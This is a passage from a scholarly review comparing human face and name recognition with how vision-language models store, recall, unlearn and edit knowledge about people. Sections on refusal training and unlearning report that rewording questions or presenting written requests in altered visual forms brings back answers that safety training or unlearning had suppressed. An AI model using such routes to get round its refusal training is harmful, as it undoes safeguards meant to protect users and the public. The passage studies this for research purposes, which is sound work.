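Cohen and colleagues reported a mistake that seems to confirm this. When asked for the spouse of the person in a picture, a model answers with the pictured person's own name. A person who made this mistake would have retrieved the name but not the fact, the reverse of what the diarists usually experienced. Cohen and colleagues' accuracy figures also support this, since models often missed facts about entities they had named.

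Neither result shows that names come before facts inside the model. Cohen and colleagues kept only the entities that a model could name, so their data could include names without facts but not the reverse. Many of their questions also concern details, such as a sibling or a parent, that most people who can name a celebrity don't know. The stage models don't require every fact to come before the name. A model that could name Williams but not say that he was an actor would be evidence against them, but Cohen and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for occupations.

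The spouse mistake also depends on the kind of answer the question requires. "Who is the spouse?" asks for a person's name, and if the model has no strong candidate, it may give the name most closely connected to the picture. The model could have held Williams's identity in some form other than his name and converted it into words only at the last step. If instead the model tends to give his name whatever the question is, "What is the occupation of the subject of this image?" should sometimes produce "Robin Williams" as well. Cohen and colleagues don't say how often the mistake occurred or whether questions about occupations produced it.

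Shahgir and colleagues provide the only layer-by-layer evidence on the order in which names and facts appear. In their logit-lens example, "Jungkook" appeared some layers before the name of his group. A drawing of a star first produced approximate words such as "triangle" and "pointed", then "star", and finally "five", for the number of its points. In both examples the label precedes an associated fact. But the method shows only the most likely word at each layer, so a fact could have been present earlier without ranking first. In the star example, one property, "pointed", did appear before the label.

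### The name as a label and as a route

A name can be a label that a model produces when it sees a face, or a route to facts about the person, whether the name appears in the question or arises inside the model. People are good at using names as cues but poor at producing them. *I recognise your name but I can't remember your face* (2019) tested memory for names and faces with the same recognition task and found a clear advantage for names, which suggests that the everyday difficulty with names lies in recalling them.

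Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, ran an experiment that separates the two roles. They invented 100 people, each with a unique name, visible attributes and a three-digit "favourite number", which stood in for private information such as a social security number. An image generator produced 100 training pictures and one test picture of each person. A language model wrote the same number of descriptions, in the style of someone describing a friend, such as "He wears a pink button-down shirt".

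Wen and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-4B to name people from either pictures alone or descriptions alone, and tested it on both. After training on varied pictures, it named nearly everyone from new pictures and about 65% from descriptions. After training on descriptions, it named nearly everyone from new descriptions but only about 36% from pictures. Larger Gemma 3 models did better on both tests, but the share of the learning that carried over hardly changed. Telling the model to recall what it had learned in the other format made no difference. Extra training on captioned pictures of similar invented people helped, but training on ordinary captioned photographs didn't.

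The pictures of a person came from the same list of attributes, which included clothing, hairstyle, accessories and background. A model could therefore have learned to recognise a pink shirt and glasses instead of a face, which would also explain how it could name people from descriptions it had never seen. The results are better evidence about links between a person's appearance, name and number than about face recognition.

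In the next experiment, the model also learned each person's favourite number from pictures, descriptions or the written name. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for all six combinations.

| Source of the name | Source of the number | Name from picture | Name from description | Number from picture | Number from description | Number from name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Pictures | 100 | 62 | 100 | 50 | 7 |
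| Pictures | Descriptions | 100 | 68 | 47 | 100 | 7 |
| Pictures | Written name | 100 | 64 | 65 | 27 | 99 |
| Descriptions | Pictures | 36 | 100 | 100 | 39 | 5 |
| Descriptions | Descriptions | 35 | 100 | 31 | 100 | 8 |
| Descriptions | Written name | 36 | 100 | 5 | 11 | 99 |

The third row is closest to the question about Williams's spouse. The model had learned to go from a picture to a name and from a name to a number, but never directly from a picture to a number. It still gave the right number for 65% of the pictures, so for most of these people it used what it had learned about the name to get from the picture to the number. If the two steps had combined perfectly, the figure would have been about 99%.

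In the last row, the name is only a label. The model named every person from a description and gave 99% of the numbers from the name, but it gave only 11% of the numbers from a description. Being able to produce the name is evidently not enough to retrieve the facts stored under it, a failure researchers call the multi-hop curse. Wen and colleagues conclude that training on pictures supports questions that combine these two steps better than training on descriptions does, but they don't explain why. Reasoning aloud, with the name written before the answer, should let the model use the name to retrieve the number, though they don't report testing this.

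The first row supports the claim that facts don't depend on the name. The model gave every number correctly from a picture, but only 7% of them from the written name. It could hardly have reached the numbers through the names, so it must have learned a separate path from the person's appearance to the number. Both stage models allow for such a path.

However, the same 7% is a serious problem for the network. If pictures lead to an identity node, and the node has two-way links to the name and the number, the name should activate the node, which should then activate the number. One could argue that the network has separate units for reading names and that this training taught the model only to produce names. That could explain the 7%, but it would make the network a worse account of people, because people who learn to call someone Mr Baker can normally also say who Mr Baker is.

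Wen and colleagues also tested whether a model can unlearn a name. Gradient ascent, a common method that reverses the usual training process, damaged the model too much, so they trained it further with a different name for each person and measured how far accuracy for the original name fell. When this training used the format in which the model had first learned the names, accuracy fell by similar proportions for pictures and descriptions. When it used the other format, the change carried over poorly. A model that had learned names from pictures and then new ones from descriptions still mostly gave the old names for pictures. If both routes shared one link from identity to name, replacing the name through either route would have replaced it for both. The model seems instead to have separate routes to the name, and one route partly depends on the other only if the model has not been trained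 on it directly.

A final experiment tested whether a model retains information that its training task doesn't require. Wen and colleagues printed each person's number on the training pictures but trained the model only to give the name. Afterwards, the model's error on the name tended to differ depending on whether the picture showed the person's own number or someone else's. A test based on this difference told the two cases apart about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The number had become a weak cue for the name, but attempts to get the model to produce the number from the picture or the name almost never succeeded.

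### Whether a name helps a model see

Shahgir and colleagues argue that VLMs compare names instead of faces, and that a VLM without a name for what it sees falls back on vague or invented descriptions. If this is right, a name would help the model recognise a person, as well as being something it produces afterwards.

Part of their evidence comes from a test in which the model had to match a marked point on an object in one photograph to one of four points in another, for example on two bicycles. Some points had common names, such as "pedal", and others didn't, such as the place where the handlebars join the stem. Qwen3-VL-8B matched 53.8% of the named points and 40.3% of the others. When it reasoned in writing first, it matched 65.3% and 47.9%. Smaller models reasoning in writing often named the part, then looked for a part with that name in the second picture. In a test of artistic style,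 Qwen3-VL-8B matched 72.0% of works by painters it could identify and 47.8% of works by painters it couldn't.

The models also matched known faces better than unknown ones, but written reasoning helped much less with faces than with shapes. The table shows the percentage of known faces and known shapes that each model matched correctly.

| Model | Known faces, direct answer | Known faces, after reasoning | Known shapes, direct answer | Known shapes, after reasoning |
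|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.1 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 84.2 | 83.2 | 93.5 | 99.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.9 | 85.2 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 49.8 | 52.7 | 50.6 | 70.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 50.4 | 48.6 | 72.7 | 91.8 |

Writing the names down helped models with stars and circles but not with faces, though it should have helped with faces too if models matched celebrities by name. One reason may be that Shahgir and colleagues counted a celebrity as known if the model named the person in just one of four pictures, so the model might write a wrong name for many of the others. But a model that often writes the wrong name probably can't rely on the name internally either, so the advantage for known faces may come partly from better visual representations of people who appear often in the training data.

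Shahgir and colleagues ran a stronger test by teaching models names for abstract shapes. The names were words for ordinary objects, human first names or random strings of characters, and all three kinds improved matching. Qwen3-VL-2B benefited most from object words, followed by human names and random strings. That order resembles the human advantage for meaningful words, but Gemma3-4B did best with random strings (65.1%), followed by object words (50.5%) and human names (41.0%). The kinds of name also differ in token length, so the experiment can't show whether meaning makes a name easier for a VLM to learn.

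Names were helpful but not necessary for matching. When Shahgir and colleagues trained models directly to match squiggles, without naming them, accuracy on new squiggles of the same complexity rose to about 99%. The models could also match mazes, which they had never seen in training and for which they had no names. The training also raised Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy at matching faces, from 41.1% to 60.4% for unknown faces and from 77.1% to 89.8% for known ones. A VLM can therefore learn to compare faces by sight, though its usual training seems to do little to encourage this.

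*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) disputes the role of names. Shahgir and colleagues had found that the image tokens at the marked shapes contained much more information than the answers used, especially for shapes without names. But the matching shapes were exact copies, so comparing the tokens there mostly detects identical pixels. Zhang instead trained a probe on the position from which the model answers. For unnamed shapes, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% of the questions correctly, while the probe reached 64%. This gap between answers and probe differed by only 1.8 percentage points for named shapes. Names improved both the answers and the information available for them, but the model still failed to use much of that information.

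Another of Zhang's results resembles the multi-hop failures in Wen and colleagues' table. Qwen3-VL-8B could name the marked shape and find a shape when given its name. Its accuracy on these separate steps implied that it would answer about 82% of the combined questions correctly, but it answered only 63% correctly. Zhang and Shahgir and colleagues used different answer formats, so their scores can't be compared directly. Zhang's experiments also didn't include faces. The face test used different pictures of the same person, so the objection about identical pixels is much weaker there.

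### Why recall runs one way

In the psychologists' network, activation can return along the link that carried it. A decoder's MLP works differently. In simplified form, its contribution to the state $h$ at one position is

$$m = \sum_k f(u_k \cdot h)\, v_k$$

where $u_k$ is the pattern that neuron $k$ detects, $v_k$ is the vector it adds, and $f$ determines how strongly it responds. Suppose $u_k$ matches the state for "Robin Williams" and $v_k$ points towards "Marsha Garces". When the question is about Garces, the state resembles $v_k$, but the neuron still responds only to $u_k$. The model needs another neuron, or another set of neurons, for the reverse fact. *DiffER* (2026) summarises earlier research on MLPs as memories in similar terms: a key gives access to its value, but the value doesn't give access to the key.

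In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the resulting failure, in which models that learned "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that required "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes how they trained models on invented celebrities so that nothing from earlier training could help. Some sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. Each celebrity appeared in only one order, and the researchers tested the models on the other.

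*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, why the reversal curse occurs. Training on forward facts fills one block of a weight matrix, while the block that would hold the reverse facts stays at zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, find that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to the many facts that appear only rarely and so may never occur in the other order. They reduced the problem by also training on reversed text in which names stayed intact.

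A model that can answer in both directions might still not have a two-way link. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared standard training, in which a model predicts the next token, with methods that hide part of a sentence for the model to fill in. On the invented celebrities, standard training gave almost no correct reverse answers. A masked version of Gemma 3 4B reached 45.0%, and BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, reached 86.4%. Both fell to 0% if the training never hid the entity that the reverse question would ask for. A model evidently can't recall an answer unless it has been trained to produce it. This would also explain why Wen and colleagues' models couldn't state the numbers printed on their training pictures.

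Coda-Forno and colleagues then tested whether a fact and its reverse shared one representation. In the MLPs, the two were far apart. A probe also could not tell the step from a fact to its reverse apart from the step to certain other facts. In one model these were unrelated facts, and in the other they were mainly facts about the same person. The researchers conclude that the models had stored the two directions as separate entries. Their probe could have missed a non-linear connection, but they found no sign of a single link that works both ways.

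Some apparent failures of reversal come from invalid questions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two parts of a sentence doesn't always produce a valid one. Marriage has a clear inverse, so a model that knows Garces was Williams's spouse should also be able to name Williams as Garces's spouse. But "Williams was an actor" doesn't imply that "actor" should bring back Williams. In the psychologists' network, the "actor" unit would activate every actor a little.

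One-way recall also occurs in models that produce images. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers taught such models to draw 600 invented people from their names. Given a name, the models drew faces with the right eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessories. But how accurately a model drew these features did not predict how accurately it described them in words. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) reports that when models had to answer with a picture, they were much better at retrieving a known item's property than at finding the item from its property. Together with Wen and colleagues' 7%, these results suggest that a model has to learn each combination of cue and answer largely separately.

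### The verdict on names and links

The claim that links run both ways fails for current VLMs. A model may answer a question and its reverse equally well about someone as famous as Williams, because its training text probably stated many facts about him in both orders. The model would then have a separate link for each direction, so a cue's failure in one direction would be little evidence about the other. In the network, a weak link should impair both directions.

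A model can recall facts about a person without using the name, at least when it learned those facts directly from pictures. It is less clear how often this happens outside experiments. LLaVA's language model learned about Williams's marriages from text, so it may reach that information mainly through the name, or through some internal state closely tied to it. A VLM trained on more pictures and longer accompanying texts could have learned other ways to reach the same information.

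The order of names and facts in VLMs remains an open question, and human research no longer offers a simple order to compare with. Repeating the Baker/baker experiment on a VLM would give a clearer answer than the spouse mistakes do. Researchers could teach a model about invented people, using each word equally often as a surname for some and an occupation for others, and then test recall from new pictures of their faces. If "baker" were easier to recall as an occupation even when only one person was a baker, the network couldn't explain the advantage, because no one else would share that fact. If the advantage appeared only when several people were bakers, that would fit the network. If there were no difference, that would suggest that a VLM treats a name as one more fact about a person.

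## Selective loss in patients and in models

The sixth prediction is that damage at different steps causes different losses. For example, someone might lose the ability to recognise Robin Williams in photographs but still recognise his name. Much of the evidence for the stage models came from patients with selective losses of this kind.

### What a double dissociation shows

Faces may be harder than names, so a patient who fails with faces but does well with names doesn't prove that the two have separate components. Chedid, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Differential Involvement of the Anterior Temporal Lobes in Famous People Semantics*, asked 15 healthy adults to classify celebrities as actors or singers. The participants averaged 1.34 seconds for faces and 1.14 seconds for names, so a general weakness could affect faces first.

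A double dissociation rules out difficulty as the only difference between two tasks. It consists of two patients with opposite losses, for example one who fails with faces but not names and another who fails with names but not faces. If faces were simply harder than names, no patient could fail with names but succeed with faces.

Even when a loss is selective, researchers may disagree about which kinds of knowledge it separates. Gainotti (2026), in *Differential aspects of familiar people recognition disorders in right and left variants*, discusses JP and MA, two patients with semantic dementia, a gradual loss of knowledge. JP, whose right temporal lobe had shrunk more, knew little about people but still knew a fair amount about objects and animals. MA, whose left temporal lobe had shrunk more, showed the opposite pattern. The researchers who described them proposed that the brain stores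 knowledge of people separately. Others later argued that the division is instead between pictures and words.

The standard objection to such inferences is that a single system can produce opposite losses when different parts of it are damaged. Suppose one store of knowledge about people has two regions. The first carries 70% of the signal from faces and 30% of the signal from names, the second carries the rest, and recognising someone from either a face or a name requires at least half of that signal. Destroying the first region leaves 30% of the face signal and 70% of the name signal, so the patient recognises people only from their names. Destroying the second has the opposite effect. Yet both regions handle both kinds of input, and neither precedes the other in processing.

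*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) reports experiments that disturbed the internal activity of VLMs such as LLaVA while they named pictures. The type of naming error depended on the level of processing affected. These models have no built-in separate stages for meaning and word choice, so the result is a reason not to infer separate components from errors. It leaves open whether the processing happens in a certain order, because training may still have given the layers different functions.

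### Losing faces, voices and names

Neurologists distinguish two forms of prosopagnosia. Patients with the apperceptive form have trouble even matching photographs of strangers. Patients with the associative form can match them but cannot pick out familiar faces or recall who the people are. In the 1986 model, the first form would come from damage to structural encoding and the second from damage at or after the face recognition units. Phonagnosia is the corresponding disorder for voices.

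The 22 case records in Gainotti's 2025 review fall into these groups:

| What the patient had trouble recognising | Patients |
|---|---|
| Faces, with no known problem for voices or names | 4 |
| Voices only | 1 |
| Faces and voices, but not names | 2 |
| Faces and voices, names not tested | 4 |
| Faces, voices and names | 11 |

Gainotti counts three of the first four patients as pure cases of a loss confined to faces. The fourth, FG, also had mild difficulty perceiving faces. The evidence is weaker than this count suggests, because one of the three pure cases had no formal test of voice recognition and another was not tested with names. The remaining pure case, MT, could no longer recognise famous people or relatives by their faces, but she identified close acquaintances by their voices and had no trouble with names. Conversely, after a stroke MM could not recognise the voices of singers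 he knew but had no difficulty with faces or names. Together, MT and MM show a double dissociation between faces and voices, which fits separate recognition units for each.

If patients in the largest group had lost only the identity node, they should be about equally poor at recognizing people from a face, a voice and a name. Gainotti found that impairment was similarly severe for names, faces and voices in only two patients. In the others whose name recognition had been tested, it was fully intact or better preserved than recognition from faces or voices. Damage to several places at once could explain this, and is a realistic possibility, since only four of the 22 patients had lesions confined to the right anterior temporal lobe.

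BD is harder to explain with a single node. He could no longer recognise people from their faces or voices but recognised them normally from their written names. In the network, this pattern requires separate damage to the face route and the voice route. Gainotti thinks this unlikely because BD's atrophy was in the inner part of the lobe and at its tip, where information from different senses converges, and not in the outer part, which processes voices. He proposes that faces and voices meet in a non-verbal representation of the person, mainly on the right, while names lead to a verbal one on the left. Both then feed into general knowledge about the person. A second patient in the case records, CO, had the same combination of losses.

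Gainotti also points out that in patients with progressive disease, face recognition usually failed before voice recognition, whereas independent disorders should begin in random order. This argument is weaker because a degenerative disease may spread along a typical path, which would produce a regular order even if the two systems were independent.

### The left and right sides in semantic dementia

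The 2025 review selected patients with right-sided damage, so it was unlikely to include anyone who had lost only names. The 2026 review fills this gap by comparing patients whose semantic dementia, or in some studies a tumour, mainly affected the left or right side of the brain. Patients with more atrophy on the left identified famous faces better than famous names, while those with more atrophy on the right identified names better than faces.

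The larger studies tested several steps separately. Yadollahikhales and colleagues compared 54 patients with mainly left-sided atrophy and 20 with mainly right-sided atrophy. The right-sided group was worse at recognising famous faces as familiar, and the left-sided group was worse at naming them. Piccininni and colleagues found a similar division in 43 patients, 32 of whom had tumours. Right-sided damage impaired familiarity for faces and voices, and left-sided damage impaired familiarity for names, but the two groups did equally well on questions about who the people were.

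Gainotti concludes that right-sided damage mainly disrupts a feeling of familiarity that comes before the retrieval of facts, and that each kind of cue has its own familiarity feeling. This favours the 1986 model over the network, because that model places familiarity before the identity node. The network can still explain these patients if the damage weakens the links from faces and voices to the node. In a smaller study, three patients with right-sided atrophy found names familiar but not faces or voices, and could give little accurate information about the people from any of these cues. To explain these three patients, the network would need damage both before and after the node.

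Gainotti also regards these results as evidence against a single hub for all knowledge. Supporters of a hub reply that its parts differ in how strongly they are connected, as in the example of the two regions. Brain scans by Chedid and colleagues give this view some support. Famous faces and famous names both activated the tips of the left and right temporal lobes. Within the left lobe, an inner region responded more to faces and an upper region more to names, while the right lobe showed no difference. The inner region also had stronger connections to visual areas.

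Chedid and colleagues cite another experiment that is hard to reconcile with a strict division between left and right. Magnetic stimulation that briefly disrupted either temporal lobe impaired people's understanding of words and pictures to a similar degree. The evidence from patients therefore supports separate input routes for faces and names, but it doesn't show whether those routes lead to one identity node, two, or a store with uneven connections.

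### What the patterns would look like in a VLM

A VLM that takes only images and text has no voice route, but the other patterns still apply. The table shows what the network version of the stage theory predicts for Williams if damage affects only one component.

| Damaged component | Questions with his photograph | Questions with his written name |
|---|---|---|
| His face recognition unit | Model fails to recognise him | Model answers normally |
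| The unit that recognises his written name | Model answers normally | Model fails to recognise the name |
| His identity node | Model fails to recognise him | Model fails to recognise the name |
| Links from his node to the facts | He is familiar, but facts are missing | The name is familiar, but facts are missing |

In each case, the model should answer questions about Tom Hanks as well as before. If the model has a single store with uneven connections, most damage should instead partly impair recall from both photographs and names, with one impaired more than the other. Separate circuits would allow the first two patterns but not the third, unless the damage affected both circuits.

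The closest artificial counterpart of prosopagnosia is the damage to Topo-Omni's face-selective units. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* reports that the model's face recognition depended on these units and not on units selective for bodies, scenes or objects. As in patients, the damage affected faces as a class, so removing one person while keeping the rest requires a more specific intervention. Researchers have mostly used unlearning for this, which is further training meant to stop a model from giving chosen information.

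### Unlearning from text and from pictures

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, tested whether information that a model has unlearned in one format also disappears in the other. Their benchmark, UNLINK-VL, contains 250 real entities, including people, landmarks, organisations and films. Two families of VLMs recognised each entity from both its name and its picture. For every fact, they wrote one question with the entity's name and an otherwise equivalent question with its picture, such as "What is the place of birth of the person in the image?" They used one picture of each entity for unlearning and a different one for testing.

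Liu and colleagues compared four training methods. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of passages that state the true facts, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) does the same with a different training objective. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer a false statement to the true one. Refusal training teaches it to give answers such as "I don't know". They applied each method either by updating all the model's weights or through LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices.

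Before unlearning, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 85.1% of the text questions and 82.6% of the picture questions about the targets. After NPO training of all weights on text, its accuracy fell to 49.8% on text but only to 71.0% on pictures. After the same training with pictures, it fell to 45.2% on pictures and 62.9% on text. Training with pictures therefore lowered accuracy in the other format more than training on text did, and all eight combinations of method and weights showed this asymmetry. Measured as a share of the original accuracy, the drop on pictures after text training was only 19 to 34% as large as the drop on text. After picture training, the drop on text was 58 to 66% as large as the drop on pictures. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B also showed the asymmetry.

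In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the target was Taylor Swift's birthplace. After NPO training on text, the model answered "I don't know the exact location" when given her name but still answered "West Reading" when shown her photograph. This is the second pattern in the table of predictions, in which a fact about a person is lost from text but not from pictures.

Such a loss is selective only if the model can still recall facts about others, so the benchmark also includes questions about 500 related entities that the model was supposed to retain. The next table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues trained all the weights. The first number in each cell is for the targets and the second for the related entities.

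| Method | Trained on text, tested on text | Trained on text, tested on pictures | Trained with pictures, tested on pictures | Trained with pictures, tested on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 30.0 / 19.1 | 8.4 / 17.0 | 30.2 / 19.3 | 18.3 / 17.3 |
| DPO | 26.2 / 10.7 | 6.8 / 7.9 | 26.6 / 10.0 | 16.7 / 8.5 |
| NPO | 35.3 / 14.9 | 11.6 / 11.9 | 37.4 / 14.7 | 22.2 / 12.5 |
| Refusal training | 32.2 / 12.2 | 10.0 / 9.1 | 33.8 / 10.9 | 20.8 / 9.9 |

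When the models were trained with text and tested with pictures, they lost about as much on related entities as on the targets, or twice as much with gradient ascent. The loss that carried over from text to pictures thus mostly affected related knowledge in general, and little of it was specific to the targets. Training with pictures did cause a target-specific loss when the models were tested with text, except with gradient ascent. The LoRA results show the same contrast, though some methods also carried a small target-specific loss from text to pictures.

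Liu and colleagues do not report results for people separately, and a model could unlearn a face differently from a landmark. Their figures therefore describe entities in general, and a person such as Williams would be only one kind.

### The opposite asymmetry for harmful answers

In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (July 2026) trained three VLMs to stop giving harmful answers, using either text requests or requests with images. They combined gradient ascent on the harmful answers with training to refuse, and added a third component to preserve normal behaviour. Training on text requests carried over better than training on requests with images.

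The models connect vision and language differently. Unlike LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP compresses each image into 32 vectors, and IDEFICS adds cross-attention layers throughout its decoder. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model did not refuse, before and after training, when the test used the other format.

| Model | Trained on text, tested on images | Trained with images, tested on text |
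|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.6 → 0.9 | 73.6 → 40.3 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 96.6 → 4.4 | 95.2 → 3.1 |
| IDEFICS-9B | 92.6 → 0.0 | 100 → 31.9 |

Text training carried over to images almost completely in all three models. Image training carried over well to text only in InstructBLIP, although it had reduced non-refusals on images to below 1% in every model. Non-refusals were counted by searching for typical refusal phrases, a crude method that treats a nonsensical reply as a failure to refuse. An automated safety classifier gave lower figures after image training, 13.9% for LLaVA and 9.7% for IDEFICS, but it missed about half of the answers that human judges considered unsafe.

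Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how closely each design connects vision with language. Three models are little evidence for this conclusion, and the results vary between runs. When the researchers repeated the image training on IDEFICS with what appears to be the same set-up, the model failed to refuse 4.2% of text requests instead of 31.9%. The lower figure would group IDEFICS with InstructBLIP rather than LLaVA.

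They also varied which part of the model the training could change. Changing the language model made the models refuse more text requests, but changing only the vision encoder, or only the component that connects it to the language model, never did. The lack of effect from changing these image-processing parts follows largely from the architecture, since a request without an image doesn't depend on them, but it still shows how damage before a meeting point behaves. When the researchers changed only the cross-attention layers of IDEFICS, non-refusals fell from 76.5% to 3.5% for requests with images and stayed at 100% for text requests. A similar intervention that affected only photographs of Williams would be the VLM equivalent of losing a face recognition unit.

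### Explaining the asymmetries

In UNLINK-VL, almost none of the specific effect of unlearning carried over from text to pictures, while roughly half carried over from pictures to text. If pictures and names led to one store, and unlearning changed only that store, the effect would have carried over fully in both directions. Separate stores don't explain the result either, because then nothing specific would have carried over.

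Separate routes into a partly shared store would allow something in between. On this account, unlearning can weaken the route it uses, the shared store, or both. Let $r$ be the loss from the route and $s$ the loss from the store. If the two simply add up, then

$$\text{loss in the trained format} = r + s, \qquad \text{loss in the other format} = s$$

For NPO, subtracting the loss on related entities leaves a specific loss of 20.4 points on text and −0.3 on pictures after training on text, so $s$ is about 0 and $r$ about 20. Training with pictures caused a specific loss of 22.7 points on pictures and 9.7 on text, so $s$ is about 10 and $r$ about 13. Losses may not simply add up in a real network, and some of the damage to related entities may come from facts they share with the targets. The account still has to explain why training with pictures would affect the shared part when training on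 text would not, because a partly shared store by itself predicts only that transfer will be incomplete.

One possible reason is that, in the models Ko and colleagues traced, including Qwen3-VL-8B, MLPs act on names in earlier layers than on photographs. Training on text could block a name in the early layers, which have little effect on photographs. Training with pictures would have to change later layers, which the model's representation of the name also passes through.

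This explanation also counts against the idea that the model gets from a picture to the facts only through the name. If the model first turned a photograph of Taylor Swift into her name and then followed the same link it uses for written questions, removing the fact for written questions should have removed it for photographs too.

However, Balaji and colleagues' measurements don't support changes in the early layers. In all three models, both kinds of training altered the weights most in the last layers, 24 to 31. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may work differently from training it to forget a birthplace, so researchers would have to repeat the measurement on UNLINK-VL. They could also restore the original weights in the early layers of a model that had unlearned Taylor Swift from text. If the explanation is right, the model should again give her birthplace when it reads her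 name, and doing the same to a model trained with pictures should change little.

The two studies' opposite results probably have more to do with their tasks than with how VLMs store knowledge. Balaji and colleagues tested text training with images of written requests. A model that can read these may treat them much like typed requests, so the training would carry over easily. A photograph of Williams contains no words, and the model has to recognise him first. After training on images, the model could have learned to refuse partly because an image was present, a cue that the text requests lacked.

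In experiments with invented people, Wen and colleagues found that unlearning a name affected text and pictures about equally only when it used the format in which the model had first learned the name. A VLM probably learned most facts about celebrities from text, so unlearning them from text should have affected pictures too, but in UNLINK-VL it hardly did. This difference could arise because Wen and colleagues removed names learned in a single round of training, whereas Liu and colleagues removed facts that may have appeared in many forms in a model's training data.

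### Why unlearning is not a lesion

A stroke destroys tissue, whereas unlearning adjusts weights until the model stops giving certain answers, which can leave the information behind them intact. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, NPO with pictures lowered accuracy on the original picture questions to 45.2%, but the model still answered 53.8% of reworded versions correctly. In Balaji and colleagues' study, presenting written requests in different visual forms brought back many of the answers that text training had suppressed.

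Their comparison of internal states supports the same conclusion. After text training, LLaVA refused nearly all harmful requests in images, yet its representations of those images had hardly changed (a similarity of 0.95, where 1 means no change). The training had apparently changed how the model uses the information at the end of processing. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly found that models which had stopped giving facts about invented people could often still identify them in other ways.

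An unlearned model may therefore resemble a patient with covert recognition more than one who has lost the knowledge. If the model fails to answer when shown Williams's photograph, it may have lost its representation of his face, its representation of his identity, or only its tendency to answer. Tests of familiarity could help distinguish these cases, but neither Liu and colleagues nor Balaji and colleagues used them.

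For the same reason, the loss in both photographs and text after training with pictures is weak evidence for an identity node. The training could change weights throughout the network, so it may have weakened two separate routes or suppressed the answers. Suppressing an entity cell that responds to both Williams's face and his name would be a more convincing test, because it involves no further training. If the model then failed only on photographs of him or only on text about him, the cell would belong to one of the routes.

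## Correcting or deleting what a model knows about one person

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to delete their personal data. Ko and colleagues point out that deleting a record from a database doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Retraining a large model without the data is usually too expensive, so researchers try to change the trained model instead. But a request to delete Robin Williams from a VLM could mean several different changes, and the stage models help distinguish them.

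### Four kinds of change

A developer could cut the link from Williams's face to his identity, remove the identity, change one fact, or remove his name. For example, the developer could change a fact by making the model name Susan Schneider, who was married to Williams when he died, as his wife instead of Marsha Garces. The table shows the answers each change should produce if the network version of the stage theory is right.

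| Question | Cut the face link | Remove the identity | Change the spouse | Remove the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph: who is this? | No name | No name | Robin Williams | No name |
| Photograph: who is his spouse? | No answer | No answer | Susan Schneider | Marsha Garces |
| Photograph: what was his occupation? | No answer | No answer | Actor | Actor |
| Text: who is the spouse of Robin Williams? | Marsha Garces | No answer | Susan Schneider | Marsha Garces |
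| Text: what was Robin Williams's occupation? | Actor | No answer | Actor | Actor |

After any of these changes, the model should still describe Williams's beard or clothes and answer questions about Tom Hanks as before. An entity cell that responded to both Williams's face and his name would be an obvious target for removing his identity, but nobody has shown that a VLM has one.

Language models seem to store the two directions of a fact separately, so a developer who changed the spouse would probably need to make another change, not shown in the table, before the model could answer "Who was Susan Schneider's husband?"

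In the last column, the name means only the label that the model produces. The written name would still work as a cue, because the network has separate units for recognising it. This change would do little for privacy, since a user who learns the pictured man's films and spouse can easily identify him. Cutting the face link is more useful for someone who accepts that facts about them are public but doesn't want strangers to identify them from a photograph.

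The closest existing test, *MC-MKE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), covers two of the four changes. It distinguishes misrecognition, in which a model takes the person in a picture for someone else, from misreading, in which it recognises the person but has a fact about them wrong. In the paper's example, a model mistakes Lionel Messi for Alexis Mac Allister and therefore answers "Liverpool" when asked for the pictured player's club. A developer could get the correct answer, "Inter Miami", by teaching the model that Mac Allister plays there, but the model would then be wrong about Mac Allister's club and would still not recognise Messi.

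Zhang and colleagues edited two models from 2023, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2. In one task they trained the model to recognise a different entity in a picture, then checked whether its factual answers changed to match. When they trained the last layer of InstructBLIP's language model, it gave the new name in 98.5% of cases but the matching fact in only 9.1%. When they instead trained the module that connects the vision encoder to the language model, the figures were 89.6% and 38.1%. Training the connecting module therefore came closer to linking the picture to a new identity than training the language model, which mainly changed the name. But accuracy on unrelated pictures fell below 1% with both methods, so the model may often have repeated the new name whatever the question was.

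Facts changed through text carried over to photographs much better, in 90.4% of cases for InstructBLIP, but accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 4%. A method called SERAC also reached 90.4% and kept accuracy on unrelated facts at 89.5%. It does this by leaving the original model unchanged and sending relevant questions to an edited copy. This could be practical, but the original model still contains the old fact.

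### Where Ko and colleagues found facts about people

Most unlearning methods need a retain set, which is data about other people that helps preserve the rest of the model's knowledge. Ko and colleagues argue that developers often no longer have this data when a deletion request arrives, and that collecting it again would create a new privacy risk. So they looked for a part of the model that they could change using only data about the people whose information they wanted to delete.

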